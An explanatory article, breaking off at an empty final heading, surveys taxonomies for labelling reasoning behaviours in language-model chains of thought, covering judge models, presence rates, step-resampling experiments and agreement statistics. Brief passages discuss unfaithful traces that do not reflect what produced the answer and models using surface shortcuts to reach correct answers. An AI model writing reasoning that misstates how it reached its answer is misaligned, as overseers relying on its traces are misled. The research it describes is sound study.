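# Taxonomies of reasoning behaviours in the chains of thought of language models, and what they show about how the models reason

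## What is a reasoning behaviour, and why do researchers count them?

A reasoning behaviour is a recognisable kind of step in the text a language model writes before it answers a problem, such as checking a result, setting a subgoal, or abandoning one approach for another. This text is called a chain of thought, a reasoning trace, or simply a trace. Researchers split traces into passages, label each passage, and compare how often each label appears in different models, on different tasks, and in transcripts of people thinking aloud. A taxonomy is a defined set of labels with rules for when each one applies. Some taxonomies have a handful of behaviours, while the one in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) has 28 elements.

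Researchers are interested in these counts because they seem to show how the models reason. Whether they do depends on how much researchers can infer from a label on a piece of text, which depends on where the text comes from.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model generates all its text this way, including the trace. The software developer Armin Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that a trace is ordinary generated text between special marker tokens, which the surrounding software uses to separate it from the final answer.

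Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so a model can use its trace as scratch paper. Once it has written an intermediate sum, for example, it can use those digits when it writes the total. But the words may not describe the computation that produced them, which takes place in the network's activations, the numerical states inside it while it processes text.

*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) traces the practice of having models write out their reasoning to a prompting trick from 2022. Researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. Developers later trained reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to write long reasoning traces without such a prompt.

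The main training method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek started from a model with no other post-training and rewarded only the accuracy and format of its output. Responses grew longer and performance rose during training. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider text it had already written, often after a word like "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek did not reward this reconsidering directly, so attempts that included it presumably ended in correct answers often enough for training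 to favour them.

The released R1 was trained in more stages. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a collection of traces, including some from R1-Zero that had been filtered and corrected by human annotators. It then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for not mixing languages. After that, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and finished with more reinforcement learning. People therefore influenced how R1's traces read, and reinforcement learning did not necessarily find every familiar phrase in them unaided.

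### Why accuracy was not enough

A reward based on the final answer doesn't specify how a model should reach it, and neither does a benchmark score. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that "you want the right answer for the right reason". Her group had found reasoning models using surface-level shortcuts to solve carefully designed visual puzzles. A correct answer raises accuracy by the same amount whether it came from a shortcut or a general method, but only the general method is likely to keep working if the puzzles change.

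Trace length is also a limited measure of how a model reasons. For each maths problem, Marjanović and colleagues found a range of lengths in which R1 was most accurate, and its accuracy was substantially lower when traces ran longer. Some of the extra text was what they call rumination, in which R1 returned to formulations of the problem that it had already considered. One trace might contain five different attempts and another of the same length might repeat one attempt five times, so telling them apart requires a description of their contents. Marjanović and colleagues describe R1's traces as following a regular order. R1 defines the problem, breaks it down to reach an interim solution, and then reconsiders that solution in repeated cycles before giving a final answer. Of two later models they examined, Qwen3 followed a similar pattern and OpenAI's gpt-oss a very different one, which neither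 accuracy nor length would have revealed.

Such descriptions are slow to produce by hand. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports traces of hundreds to more than a thousand steps from a small Qwen3 model in thinking mode, where a step is a block of text between blank lines. Most studies therefore use a second language model, called a judge, to label the traces, with a prompt that sets out the taxonomy. They usually summarise the judge's output as a presence rate, the share of traces in which a given behaviour appears. If the judge finds verification in 60 traces out of 100, its presence rate is 60%, whether each of those traces contains one check or ten.

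### One trace and three claims about it

Suppose a model receives the problem 17 × 24. It computes 340 + 68 = 408, writes "Wait, let me check", computes 240 + 168 = 408, and answers 408. A judge might label the parts like this:

| Passage | Arithmetic behind it | Plausible label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4 | Decomposition, computation |
| "Wait, let me check" | None | Verification (announcement) |
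| 240 + 168 = 408 | 10 × 24 plus 7 × 24 | Verification (recomputation) |
| 408 | None | Final answer |

Even here, the judge has to infer from the numbers that 24 was split into 20 and 4, because that step isn't written in the trace. Taxonomies may also differ on whether the announcement and the recomputation count as one act of verification or two.

The more serious trouble is that "this trace contains verification" can mean three different things.

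The label "checking" can be a claim about the text, namely that the passage reads as an instance of checking. A presence rate is a tally of such claims. The evidence for one is a clear definition and agreement among the readers, human or machine, who apply it. The 17 × 24 trace easily meets this standard, since it announces a check and then reaches the same product by another route.

It can be a functional claim, that the passage changed how likely the model was to reach its answer. No amount of careful reading will establish this, but an experiment can. Cut the trace just before "Wait", let the model continue from there 50 times, and count how many continuations end in 408. Then do the same with the check left in. Du and colleagues call the difference the advantage of the step:

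$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *s* is the problem plus the trace so far, and *a* is the step in question. *V(s)* is the probability that a continuation from *s* ends in the chosen outcome, and *Q(s,a)* is the same probability after *a* is added. The outcome can be either the correct answer or the original trace's answer; for 17 × 24, both are 408. If 49 of 50 continuations reached 408 without the check and all 50 did with it, the estimated advantage would be 0.02. Du and colleagues call a step consequential only when they are at least 95% confident that its advantage exceeds 0.1 in size, so this check would fall well short.

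Their example comes from a competition geometry problem. At one point the trace mentioned a possible error in the problem setup, which made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer. Later it mentioned a possible error in the coordinates of one point. This exposed a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. Both steps read as self-checking, and a taxonomy would correctly give them the same label.

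A check with an advantage near zero may still be useful, though. *V(s)* averages over everything the model might have written instead, and some of those continuations will also include checks. A check that finds nothing wrong in this trace might also correct an error in another trace, where the first sum came out as 398. Advantage describes one step in one trace, so a functional claim about verification in general needs measurements from many traces.

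A label can also be a mechanistic claim that the network carried out the operation it names. For verification, this would mean computing the product a second time and comparing the result with the first. But 408 is already in the model's input by the time it reaches the end of the second sum, so the network could produce the same text by copying that number instead of adding 240 and 168.

An easy way to start separating these possibilities is to change the first total to 418 and let the model continue. It would write 418 again if it were copying the total, and 408 if it were computing it. Better evidence has to come from the activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, to find out whether they contain the correct sum before the model writes it. Since a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, researchers can then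 alter those activations and see whether the written total changes.

The three claims can be true or false in most combinations. Copying the total might still make the model more likely to stop and commit to 408, so the passage would have a function without the mechanism its label suggests. A real recomputation might not change that probability. Text can also have a function without containing any readable behaviour. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a legible chain of thought.

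Faithfulness, a related but broader idea, is the degree to which a trace describes what determined the answer. If the network had memorised 17 × 24 = 408 from its training data and wrote the arithmetic only because worked solutions usually contain some, the trace would be unfaithful even though every line was true. One way researchers test for this is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions that the model used it.

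Researchers disagree about how much a chain of thought reveals about the way a model reasons. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks the trace mostly fills the model's input with text that makes the right answer easier to retrieve. If he is right, the label "verification" could describe the text accurately but not what the model is doing. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a similar worry about programmers who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND", which assumed that the code understood something. He suggested calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it did. Similarly, renaming verification "label 7" would make it clearer that its presence in, say, 60% of traces is a finding about text, and that claims about care or self-correction need separate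 evidence.

### Whose traces are open to study

Researchers can count reasoning behaviours only if they can read the traces, and for many of the strongest models they can't. OpenAI's developer guide, in an edition that covers GPT-6.2, describes the reasoning items in its API as opaque and says that the API does not return their text. According to an earlier edition, *Reasoning models*, developers could request a summary instead, and in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* the company gave safety as its reason for showing only summaries. Anthropic's documentation, *Thinking*, states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." A different model writes the summaries that developers can see, and on Anthropic's newer models these are hidden unless the developer asks for them. Google outputs only summaries of Gemini's thoughts. SpaceXSI, the company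 behind Grok, encrypts the reasoning and offers summaries for grok-4.7, according to its guide *Reasoning*.

Anthropic used to share more of its models' reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. Companies may also describe a text as a released chain of thought when it is something else. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind its 2026 proof on the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, but the release was a rewritten summary that two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

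For this kind of research, a summary is a poor substitute for the full chain of thought. A model summarising the 17 × 24 trace might mention that the product was confirmed, or it might leave the check out as too trivial. A presence rate computed from such summaries would therefore partly measure the habits of the model that wrote them. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all report the number of reasoning tokens, so outsiders can see how long the hidden reasoning is, although they can't count the checks in it.

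Many models' raw chains of thought are still available to read. According to its guide *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek returns the chain of thought alongside the answer for its V4 models. OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass the raw chain of thought on to users. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, returns the chains of thought of reasoning models from the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families in a separate field.

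A textual claim requires only the text of the trace. A functional claim also requires restarting the model repeatedly from partway through its own trace, and a mechanistic claim requires the activations, which in practice means having the weights. Researchers therefore tend to use small open-weight models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) studied activations in models of 14 and 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, which has 671 billion. Du and colleagues ran their step-by-step resampling on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with thinking mode off to limit compute. With it on, they used only the smallest model and left out traces of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total.

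Results from such models may not apply to the largest ones. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine all accepted this about negative findings in particular, and Bubeck dismissed some earlier negative findings as quirks of obsolete models. Outsiders can't easily check whether he is right, because OpenAI withholds the traces they would need.

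## How is a taxonomy of reasoning behaviours built?

Before labelling any traces, researchers decide which behaviours to list, how much text each label covers, and whether a passage can have more than one label. The list may come from a theory of human thinking, from reading a sample of traces, or from software that groups similar material. Because of these decisions, two taxonomies can give very different rates of verification for the same trace, even when everyone applies the rules correctly.

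### Starting from theories of human thinking

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, list only four behaviours. Verification is checking an intermediate result, backtracking is giving up an approach after finding an error, subgoal setting is breaking a problem into steps, and backward chaining is working from the desired result towards the starting point. They wanted to explain why some small models improve more than others under reinforcement learning. Their main test was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

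They chose these four because they depart from linear reasoning, resemble what expert problem solvers do, and are easy to identify in text. They don't claim the list is complete. Ease of identification is a sensible criterion, but it favours behaviours that models put into words. During training, their Qwen model wrote fewer comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and began trying one combination after another until one worked. A judge looking for evaluative language would find less verification in the later traces, although the model was presumably still rejecting wrong totals.

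A longer list comes from mathematics education. Alan Schoenfeld developed his Episode Theory from hundreds of hours of tape of students thinking aloud while they worked on unfamiliar maths problems. It has six episodes: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied them to R1's answers to questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. R1 writes out much smaller steps than a student says aloud, which made some sentences hard to label. For example, a sentence that plans how to check an answer is arguably both Plan and Verify.

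They solved this by giving each paragraph one of three labels (General, Explore or Verify) and each sentence one of seven. The seventh sentence label is Monitor, which they added for hesitations and transitions such as "But wait, hold on." Two of the researchers tried a draft guidebook on five traces each and revised the ambiguous definitions. The finished set has 38 traces, with 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences. Even a scheme taken from an established theory changed when people applied it to a model's text, and it kept changing. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), which reuses the episodes to study shorter traces, describes a version with an eighth category, Answer.

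Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, borrow a different educational framework, which arranges thinking in six levels: Remembering, Understanding, Applying, Analyzing, Evaluating and Creating. These levels describe the kind of thinking a step expresses, whereas Schoenfeld's episodes describe the step's role in solving the problem. Repeating the question word for word is Remembering and paraphrasing it is Understanding, but Schoenfeld's scheme puts both under Read. Remembering also includes recalling a theorem, which Schoenfeld's scheme puts under Analyze.

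*Probing the "Psyche" of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed of these theory-led schemes. The scheme draws on logic, education and cognitive psychology, and has 17 categories in five groups: Analysis, Inference, Judgment, Suggestion and Reflection. Some of the boundaries look hard to apply. Outlining a solution plan counts as Problem Structuring, a kind of Analysis, but proposing a plan counts as Strategic Planning, a kind of Suggestion. To separate Suggestion from Judgment, Chen and colleagues ask whether an idea follows from earlier reasoning or arrives more intuitively. But an idea may still have followed from earlier reasoning when the trace gives no reason for it.

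### Starting from the traces

Marjanović and colleagues read R1's traces and found four stages in a regular order, which they named problem definition, blooming cycle (the first pass, up to an interim answer), reconstruction cycle and final decision.

DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology first sets out six stages that recur in accounts of human problem solving, then compares them with R1's chains of thought. People sometimes answer quickly by analogy or rule of thumb, which R1 rarely does. R1 also plans while it executes, so the taxonomy's "blooming cycle" combines planning and execution, which the human list separates. If the annotators had used the human stages, they would have had to split R1's text into planning and execution without a clear place to divide it.

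By reading the chains, Marjanović and colleagues also found differences among the reconstruction cycles. Besides rumination, they describe re-blooms, in which R1 tries a new way of breaking down the problem and follows it through, and abandonments, in which it drops a new idea early. To tell a re-bloom from rumination, an annotator has to know what R1 has already tried, possibly thousands of words earlier.

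Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, used a more formal procedure to study traces from code generation and bug fixing. They developed their codebook over four rounds of 12 traces each, with short, medium and long traces in every round and equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In the first round, three annotators created categories as they read. Two of them refined the list in later rounds, until they found no repeated pattern that needed a new category. All three then independently labelled eight new traces to check whether they agreed, and two annotators applied the codebook to another 104 traces containing 3,943 segments.

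Huang and colleagues ended up with six categories: Sensemaking, Diagnosis and Localization, Strategy Formation, Verification, Revision and Repair, and Closure. Diagnosis and Localization means explaining a likely failure or finding the code responsible for it. It accounts for 46.1% of the bug-fixing segments and none of the code-generation segments, where the model has no failing program to diagnose. The category might never have appeared if they had read only code-generation traces. Their main sample also leaves out traces longer than 3,000 tokens, a limit below the median length of Qwen3-32B's bug-fixing traces. Any behaviour that mainly appears late in very long traces could therefore be missing or rare.

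### Letting software propose the categories

A fixed list limits an analysis to what its designers already know about, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*. Their alternative has five steps:

1. A language model reads traces and proposes criteria for classifying them, each consisting of two opposites, such as top-down and bottom-up.
2. An embedding model converts each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
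3. A clustering algorithm groups nearby vectors, and the most central criterion in each group represents the rest.
4. A language model writes a rubric describing the two sides of each remaining criterion.
5. A language model decides which side each response falls on and writes a report on the pattern.

Responses from three models on three benchmarks yielded 4,057 criteria, which the clustering reduced to six dimensions, including reasoning type, verification focus and whether the approach is top-down or bottom-up. When Lee and colleagues ran the method on safety benchmarks, they found dimensions that had not appeared for the maths and science questions, such as whether a response prevents risks or engages with them.

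In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou clustered only the first three tokens of each sentence. They analysed 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks and found seven recurring "operators", including backtracking, inferring and hypothesizing. All seven appeared in every model family and subject area. Three language models assigned held-out samples to the operators and matched the clustering 70–76% of the time.

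Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025), in *Cognitive Flow*, do not use clustering. They give a language model 1,000 randomly chosen reasoning steps and ask it for a set of labels with definitions and examples. A second model then applies the labels to every step. They generate separate sets for elementary, high-school and college maths, always from R1's traces. They use these sets to compare R1 with three smaller models trained on its outputs and with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from a different family. The labels are suitable for testing how closely the smaller models imitate R1, but less so for describing QwQ-32B, because a behaviour found only in that model's traces would have no label of its own.

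### Labelling the links between steps

Labelling a single passage as a check doesn't record what it checks. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) represents a trace as a graph, where the nodes are steps and each edge is a relation from an earlier step to a later one. There are eight types of node: Planning, Fact, Reasoning, Restatement, Assumption, Example, Reflection and Conclusion. A further label, Context, covers text supplied by the user.

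The taxonomy represents verification as one of its 14 edge types, not as a node type. This edge links an earlier step to the Planning step that begins checking it. Other edges show whether a later step supports or attacks an earlier one, whether one plan replaces another, and which premises lead to which result. The graph can therefore show whether a check confirmed or contradicted an answer, and which step was at fault.

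In *ReasoningFlow*, most nodes are sentences, but a sentence with two functions is split into two nodes. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes a Reasoning node followed by a Planning node. This level of detail makes annotation laborious. QwQ-32B's traces on competition maths problems average about 456 nodes, so an edge could connect any of over 100,000 pairs. *ReasoningFlow* tested the scheme by hand on 31 traces, then used Gemini models to annotate 1,260 more.

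### One passage under three schemes

Marjanović and colleagues print a trace in which R1 works out the total fibre needed for a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 reaches the correct answer, 3, and then starts a reconstruction cycle. The table shows how one could label most of the next few sentences using the published definitions of three schemes.

| R1's text | Gandhi's four behaviours | Schoenfeld's episodes, by sentence | ReasoningFlow |
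| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here." | Verification, counted once for the passage | Monitor or Verify | Planning, with a *verify* edge from the earlier answer |
| "The problem says 'half that much white fiber.'" | Part of the same check | Read | Restatement |
| "So, 'that much' refers to the blue fiber, right?" | Part of the same check | Analyze | Reasoning |
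| "So, if blue is 2, then half of blue is 1." | Part of the same check | Implement | Reasoning |
| "So, 2 + 1 is indeed 3." | Part of the same check | Implement or Verify | Conclusion, with a *support* edge from the earlier answer |
| "That seems straightforward." | Part of the same check | Monitor or Verify | Reflection, with a *positive* edge |

The amount of verification in this passage depends on the taxonomy. Gandhi and colleagues' method would count one occurrence. Under Schoenfeld's episodes, the whole paragraph is Verify at the paragraph level, but at the sentence level between none and half of the sentences are, depending on how the annotator resolves three borderline cases. In ReasoningFlow, the passage has one *verify* edge. All of these measures are defensible, but rates based on different ones can't be compared.

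The labels also can't be converted afterwards. Analyze and Implement both become Reasoning in ReasoningFlow, so a Reasoning label can't be traced back to one or the other. Read resembles Restatement, but Restatement also covers repetition of the model's own earlier steps. A Verify label doesn't identify the step the model was checking, so it isn't enough to draw an edge.

Schemes that share names have a similar problem. Marjanović and colleagues treat the word "wait" as the start of a reconstruction cycle, while Li and colleagues can label it Monitor. In *DESIGNER* (2025), a paper on generating training questions, a prompt for filtering web text lists "Wait" as an example of backtracking. The robe passage would not be backtracking under Gandhi and colleagues' definition, because R1 doesn't abandon anything in it. A classifier prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training a reasoning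 model, explicitly excludes such cases by counting a step as backtracking only if it reverses course.

Other papers also use Gandhi and colleagues' four names with different meanings. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) attributes its definitions to them, but its definition of backtracking includes going back to explore an alternative even if nothing has gone wrong. Its definition of verification requires a systematic check of each step, which the robe passage may or may not satisfy. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) gives "Step 1... Step 2..." as an example of subgoal setting, so a model could raise its count by numbering its paragraphs. If two of these papers report different amounts of backtracking, the first thing to compare is their prompts.

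### How the unit and the labelling rule affect the results

The schemes differ in how they divide a trace and in how many labels each part can have.

| Scheme | Unit of text | Labels allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gandhi's four behaviours | Whole trace | A separate count for each behaviour |
| Schoenfeld's episodes | Paragraph and sentence | One at each level |
| Bloom's levels | Step chosen by a language model | One |
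| *Psyche* categories | Text between blank lines | All that apply |
| R1's four stages | Cycle of any length | One |
| Coding codebook | Text between blank lines, with long blocks split further | One main label |
| *CoT Encyclopedia* | Whole response | One side of each pair |
| *ReasonOps* | Sentence, grouped by its opening | One |
| *Cognitive Flow* | Text between blank lines | One |
| *ReasoningFlow* | Sentence or part of a sentence | One per node, plus edges |

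Blank lines are a popular place to split a chain of thought because a program can find them without interpreting the text, but Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's line breaks don't consistently match units of thought. Splitting at blank lines also makes the results depend on layout. If a model spends four paragraphs solving a problem and one checking the answer, verification makes up 20% of the units. If it spread the same solution over nine paragraphs by giving each line of algebra its own, verification would make up only 10%. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting segments longer than about 220 tokens at words such as "Now" and "Wait". *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* avoids it by measuring the share of tokens in each kind of sentence.

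Sentences are more regular, but a sentence may not contain enough information to label it. "2 + 1 is 3" is a calculation the first time it appears and part of a check the second time. The classifier in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* receives each sentence together with the one before it. In the robe trace, the sentence before the final sum is "So, white is 1", and the sentence introducing R1's check comes several sentences earlier, so the classifier would have to rely on the word "indeed" to label the sum as part of a check.

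Zoumpoulidi and colleagues let Llama-3.3-70B choose the boundaries between steps, since a single piece of thinking may run over several sentences. This produces more natural but less uniform units, and the boundaries then need checking. The two human annotators labelled steps that the model had already separated, so their agreement is little evidence that the boundaries were right. One researcher checked the segmentation separately, on 50 samples. ReasoningFlow's annotators also labelled text that had already been divided, in their case by one person.

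The choice of unit can also leave out a behaviour altogether. *ReasoningFlow* reports about 19 local checks per trace, in which the model questions a recent step while still working towards an answer, and about six checks of a finished answer. In a scheme with four long stages, many of those local checks would fall within the blooming cycle and not be labelled separately.

Giving each unit only one label makes it simple to calculate each label's share and to see which labels tend to follow which. Huang and colleagues, for instance, can show that code generation often goes from Strategy Formation to Verification and back. But the shares have to add up to 100%, so a larger share for one label leaves less for the others. Verification makes up 34.3% of segments in code generation and 4.8% in bug fixing, and part of that gap may arise because some segments that check code are labelled Diagnosis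 and Localization instead. A segment that works through a failing test could count as checking because it examines the code's behaviour, but Huang and colleagues point out that the prompts present failing tests as evidence for finding the bug, so the segment may be labelled as diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues allow several labels per block because one block may contain several mental processes. Gandhi and colleagues' separate questions have the same effect. "To reach 75, we first need a multiple of 5" could then reasonably count as both subgoal setting and backward chaining, so the totals for the two behaviours would partly measure the same sentences. The prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* makes the judge choose between them, which removes the double counting but makes the result depend on how the judge handles such cases.

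### What comes with a borrowed name

Category names taken from psychology carry assumptions about people. In Bloom's taxonomy, Remembering means retrieving knowledge from long-term memory. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues apply the label both when a model recalls a theorem and when it repeats the question. A student who can no longer see the question might need memory for both, but a language model has the question in its input, while any theorem that isn't there must come from its training. ReasoningFlow labels the repeated question Restatement and the recalled theorem Fact. This distinction suits language models better, although annotators still have to infer from the text where a statement came from.

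The label "Monitor" has a similar problem. In people, monitoring means tracking how well the work is going and adjusting to it. Li and colleagues apply the label to hesitant sentences, which may or may not reflect that process. Marjanović and colleagues doubt that R1 monitors itself in this sense, because it keeps re-examining points just after writing that it is confident about them.

A borrowed framework can also make a model look more human than the evidence warrants. Li and colleagues find that Implement often follows Plan, and they treat the pattern of transitions as a sign of strong alignment with human behaviour. But they define Plan as announcing the next step and Implement as carrying out a planned strategy, so almost any text that describes its steps before performing them will show this pattern. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues report that traces run from Remembering through Understanding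 and Applying to Evaluating, in line with Bloom's hierarchy. Much of that order is hard to avoid, since a model can't check a calculation it hasn't made. Analyzing, the level that could have tested the idea, comes after Applying in Bloom's hierarchy but peaks in the first fifth of most traces, before Applying becomes dominant.

Chen and colleagues use human thought as a descriptive lens, and state that reasoning traces are not direct simulations of cognitive mechanisms. Huang and colleagues say their codebook is not evidence about human cognition. Its plain category names, such as Strategy Formation and Closure, make that easier to remember.

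### Does clustering remove the designer's assumptions?

Clustering removes one assumption, since nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours exist. For example, it produced the safety dimensions in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, which annotators using only Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours could not have found.

The designer still decides what the algorithm receives. *The CoT Encyclopedia* asks a language model for pairs of opposites, so every dimension it finds has that form, and a response that starts top-down and switches to bottom-up still has to go on one side. The embedding model determines which criteria count as similar, and the researchers choose how finely to divide them. A language model that has learned the usual vocabulary for reasoning then writes the final names, which may be why verification appears again.

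Lee and colleagues evaluated their approach with four human annotators, who each judged 25 responses. The annotators found analyses based on the four predefined behaviours reasonable in 51% of cases, compared with 92–97% for the stages of the new method. This is decent evidence that the new method's descriptions fit the responses better, but other descriptions might also seem reasonable, and some might be more informative.

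The choice of features matters even more in *ReasonOps*. Three opening tokens are enough to pick out "Wait, let me", but the recomputation in the robe passage begins with "So", like an ordinary inference, and the method would probably group it with inferring. It would also have trouble with the checking that Gandhi and colleagues saw in their Qwen model, which evaluated its attempts without putting the evaluation into words. The clusters are groups of sentence openings, so calling one of them "backtracking" adds an interpretation.

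Different taxonomies can lead to different conclusions about whether reasoning models resemble one another. In *ReasonOps*, a classifier given only the distribution of operators could identify which model wrote a trace with a score of 0.987, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Lee, Queen and Zou conclude that each model family has its own reasoning fingerprint. *ReasoningFlow*, which counts combinations of steps and relations, finds that R1 and QwQ-32B are very similar. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, is 0.010, compared with 0.083 between related models without reasoning training.

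Both findings could be true, because small but consistent differences are enough to identify a model. The fingerprint might also consist largely of habits of phrasing, such as a preference for "Hmm" over "Wait". Researchers could test this by paraphrasing the sentence openings without changing the steps, then running the clustering again. If the same operators and fingerprint still appeared, they would be less likely to be artefacts of wording.

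## How do labels become a presence rate, and what distorts it?

Once a judge has labelled every trace, the presence rate is easy to calculate. Most of the error comes from how researchers collect traces, write definitions and prompt the judge. Adjusting the rate for trace length can add more.

| Stage | What researchers do | Error that can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Generate traces and drop unusable ones | Cut-off traces lack behaviours that come late |
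| Segmentation | Divide each trace, or leave it whole | Layout changes the number of units |
| Guidelines | Define each behaviour and give examples | A definition covers too much or too little |
| Judge prompt | Give a model the guidelines and the trace | Other information in the prompt affects the labels |
| Labelling | Record a yes, a no or a score | The judge misses real instances or marks false ones |
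| Aggregation | Average the labels | Long traces or common problem types dominate |
| Normalisation | Adjust for trace length | The adjustment is too small or too large |

### From the trace to the label

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models. They wanted to find which behaviours are more common in reasoning models than in instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to write long chains of thought. They limited the text models' responses to a maximum length that ranged from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. A response that reaches its limit stops before any final check, so even a perfect judge would find less verification in it than the model would have written with a higher limit.

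GPT-4o labelled each response as a whole, which avoids the problems of segmentation but makes the labels depend heavily on the definitions. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* gives unusually full guidelines for each of its 28 elements: a definition, a list of signs to look for in the text, a scoring rubric, worked examples, and instructions for marking where the element starts and ends. The researchers refined these guidelines on a pilot set of human transcripts, so the signs may suit speech better than a model's writing. GPT-4.1 then applied the guidelines to about 192,000 model traces.

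Both studies label self-awareness but define it somewhat differently. *Cognitive Foundations* defines it as assessing one's own knowledge and abilities and whether the task is solvable, and one of its examples is a person remarking that they are not good at this type of problem. Nyandwi and colleagues ask whether the model notes that the available information is not enough to reach some conclusion. "The problem doesn't give the radius" meets their definition, but the remark about ability probably doesn't.

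The judge prompt can also include more than the trace and the guidelines. For each response, Nyandwi and colleagues' judge labels every behaviour in their taxonomy, identifies reasoning errors and rates the overall quality of the reasoning. A low quality rating could therefore affect the labels for behaviours such as planning or goal tracking, which are supposed to be separate from quality. The judge also receives the correct answer, which could have a similar effect.

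Finally, the presence rate depends on what counts as present. GPT-4.1 scores each of the 28 elements as absent (0), partially present (1) or present (2), and the presence rate counts only the 2s. Suppose two models both average 0.8 on verification. One might score 2 in 40% of its traces and 0 in the rest, while the other scores 1 in 80% of its traces and 0 in the rest. Their presence rates would be 40% and zero. *Cognitive Foundations* also reports mean scores, which makes such differences in scoring patterns easier to notice.

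### How to measure agreement between judges

The usual test of a set of labels is to have two judges, human or machine, label the same traces. Percent agreement is the share of cases in which they give the same label. It can be high by chance when a behaviour is rare. If two judges each marked a behaviour as present in a random 6% of traces, they would still agree on about 89% of all traces, because both would mark most traces as absent.

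Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both judges assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges label 100 traces for a rare behaviour, with these results:

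| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Judge A: yes** | 2 | 4 |
| **Judge A: no** | 4 | 90 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 traces. Each answers yes for 6% of the traces, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which most researchers would consider poor.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two judges and a yes-or-no label, that estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes labels. The estimate is low when labels are lopsided, on the assumption that most cases were easy and little of the agreement was luck. With π = 0.06, chance agreement is only 0.113 and AC1 is 0.91, which looks excellent.

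The two statistics differ so much only because the behaviour is rare. If the judges had agreed on 46 yeses and 46 noes, with the same eight disagreements, both statistics would be 0.84. For a rare behaviour, the table itself is more informative. At least one judge found the behaviour in ten traces, but both found it in only two of them. AC1 is high because the judges agreed that the other traces lacked it.

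Both judges would still report a presence rate of 6%. A rate can be reproducible even when the judges mostly disagree about which traces show the behaviour. This may be acceptable if only the rate matters, but it would undermine any attempt to test whether traces with the behaviour had better answers.

### How reliable are the published labels?

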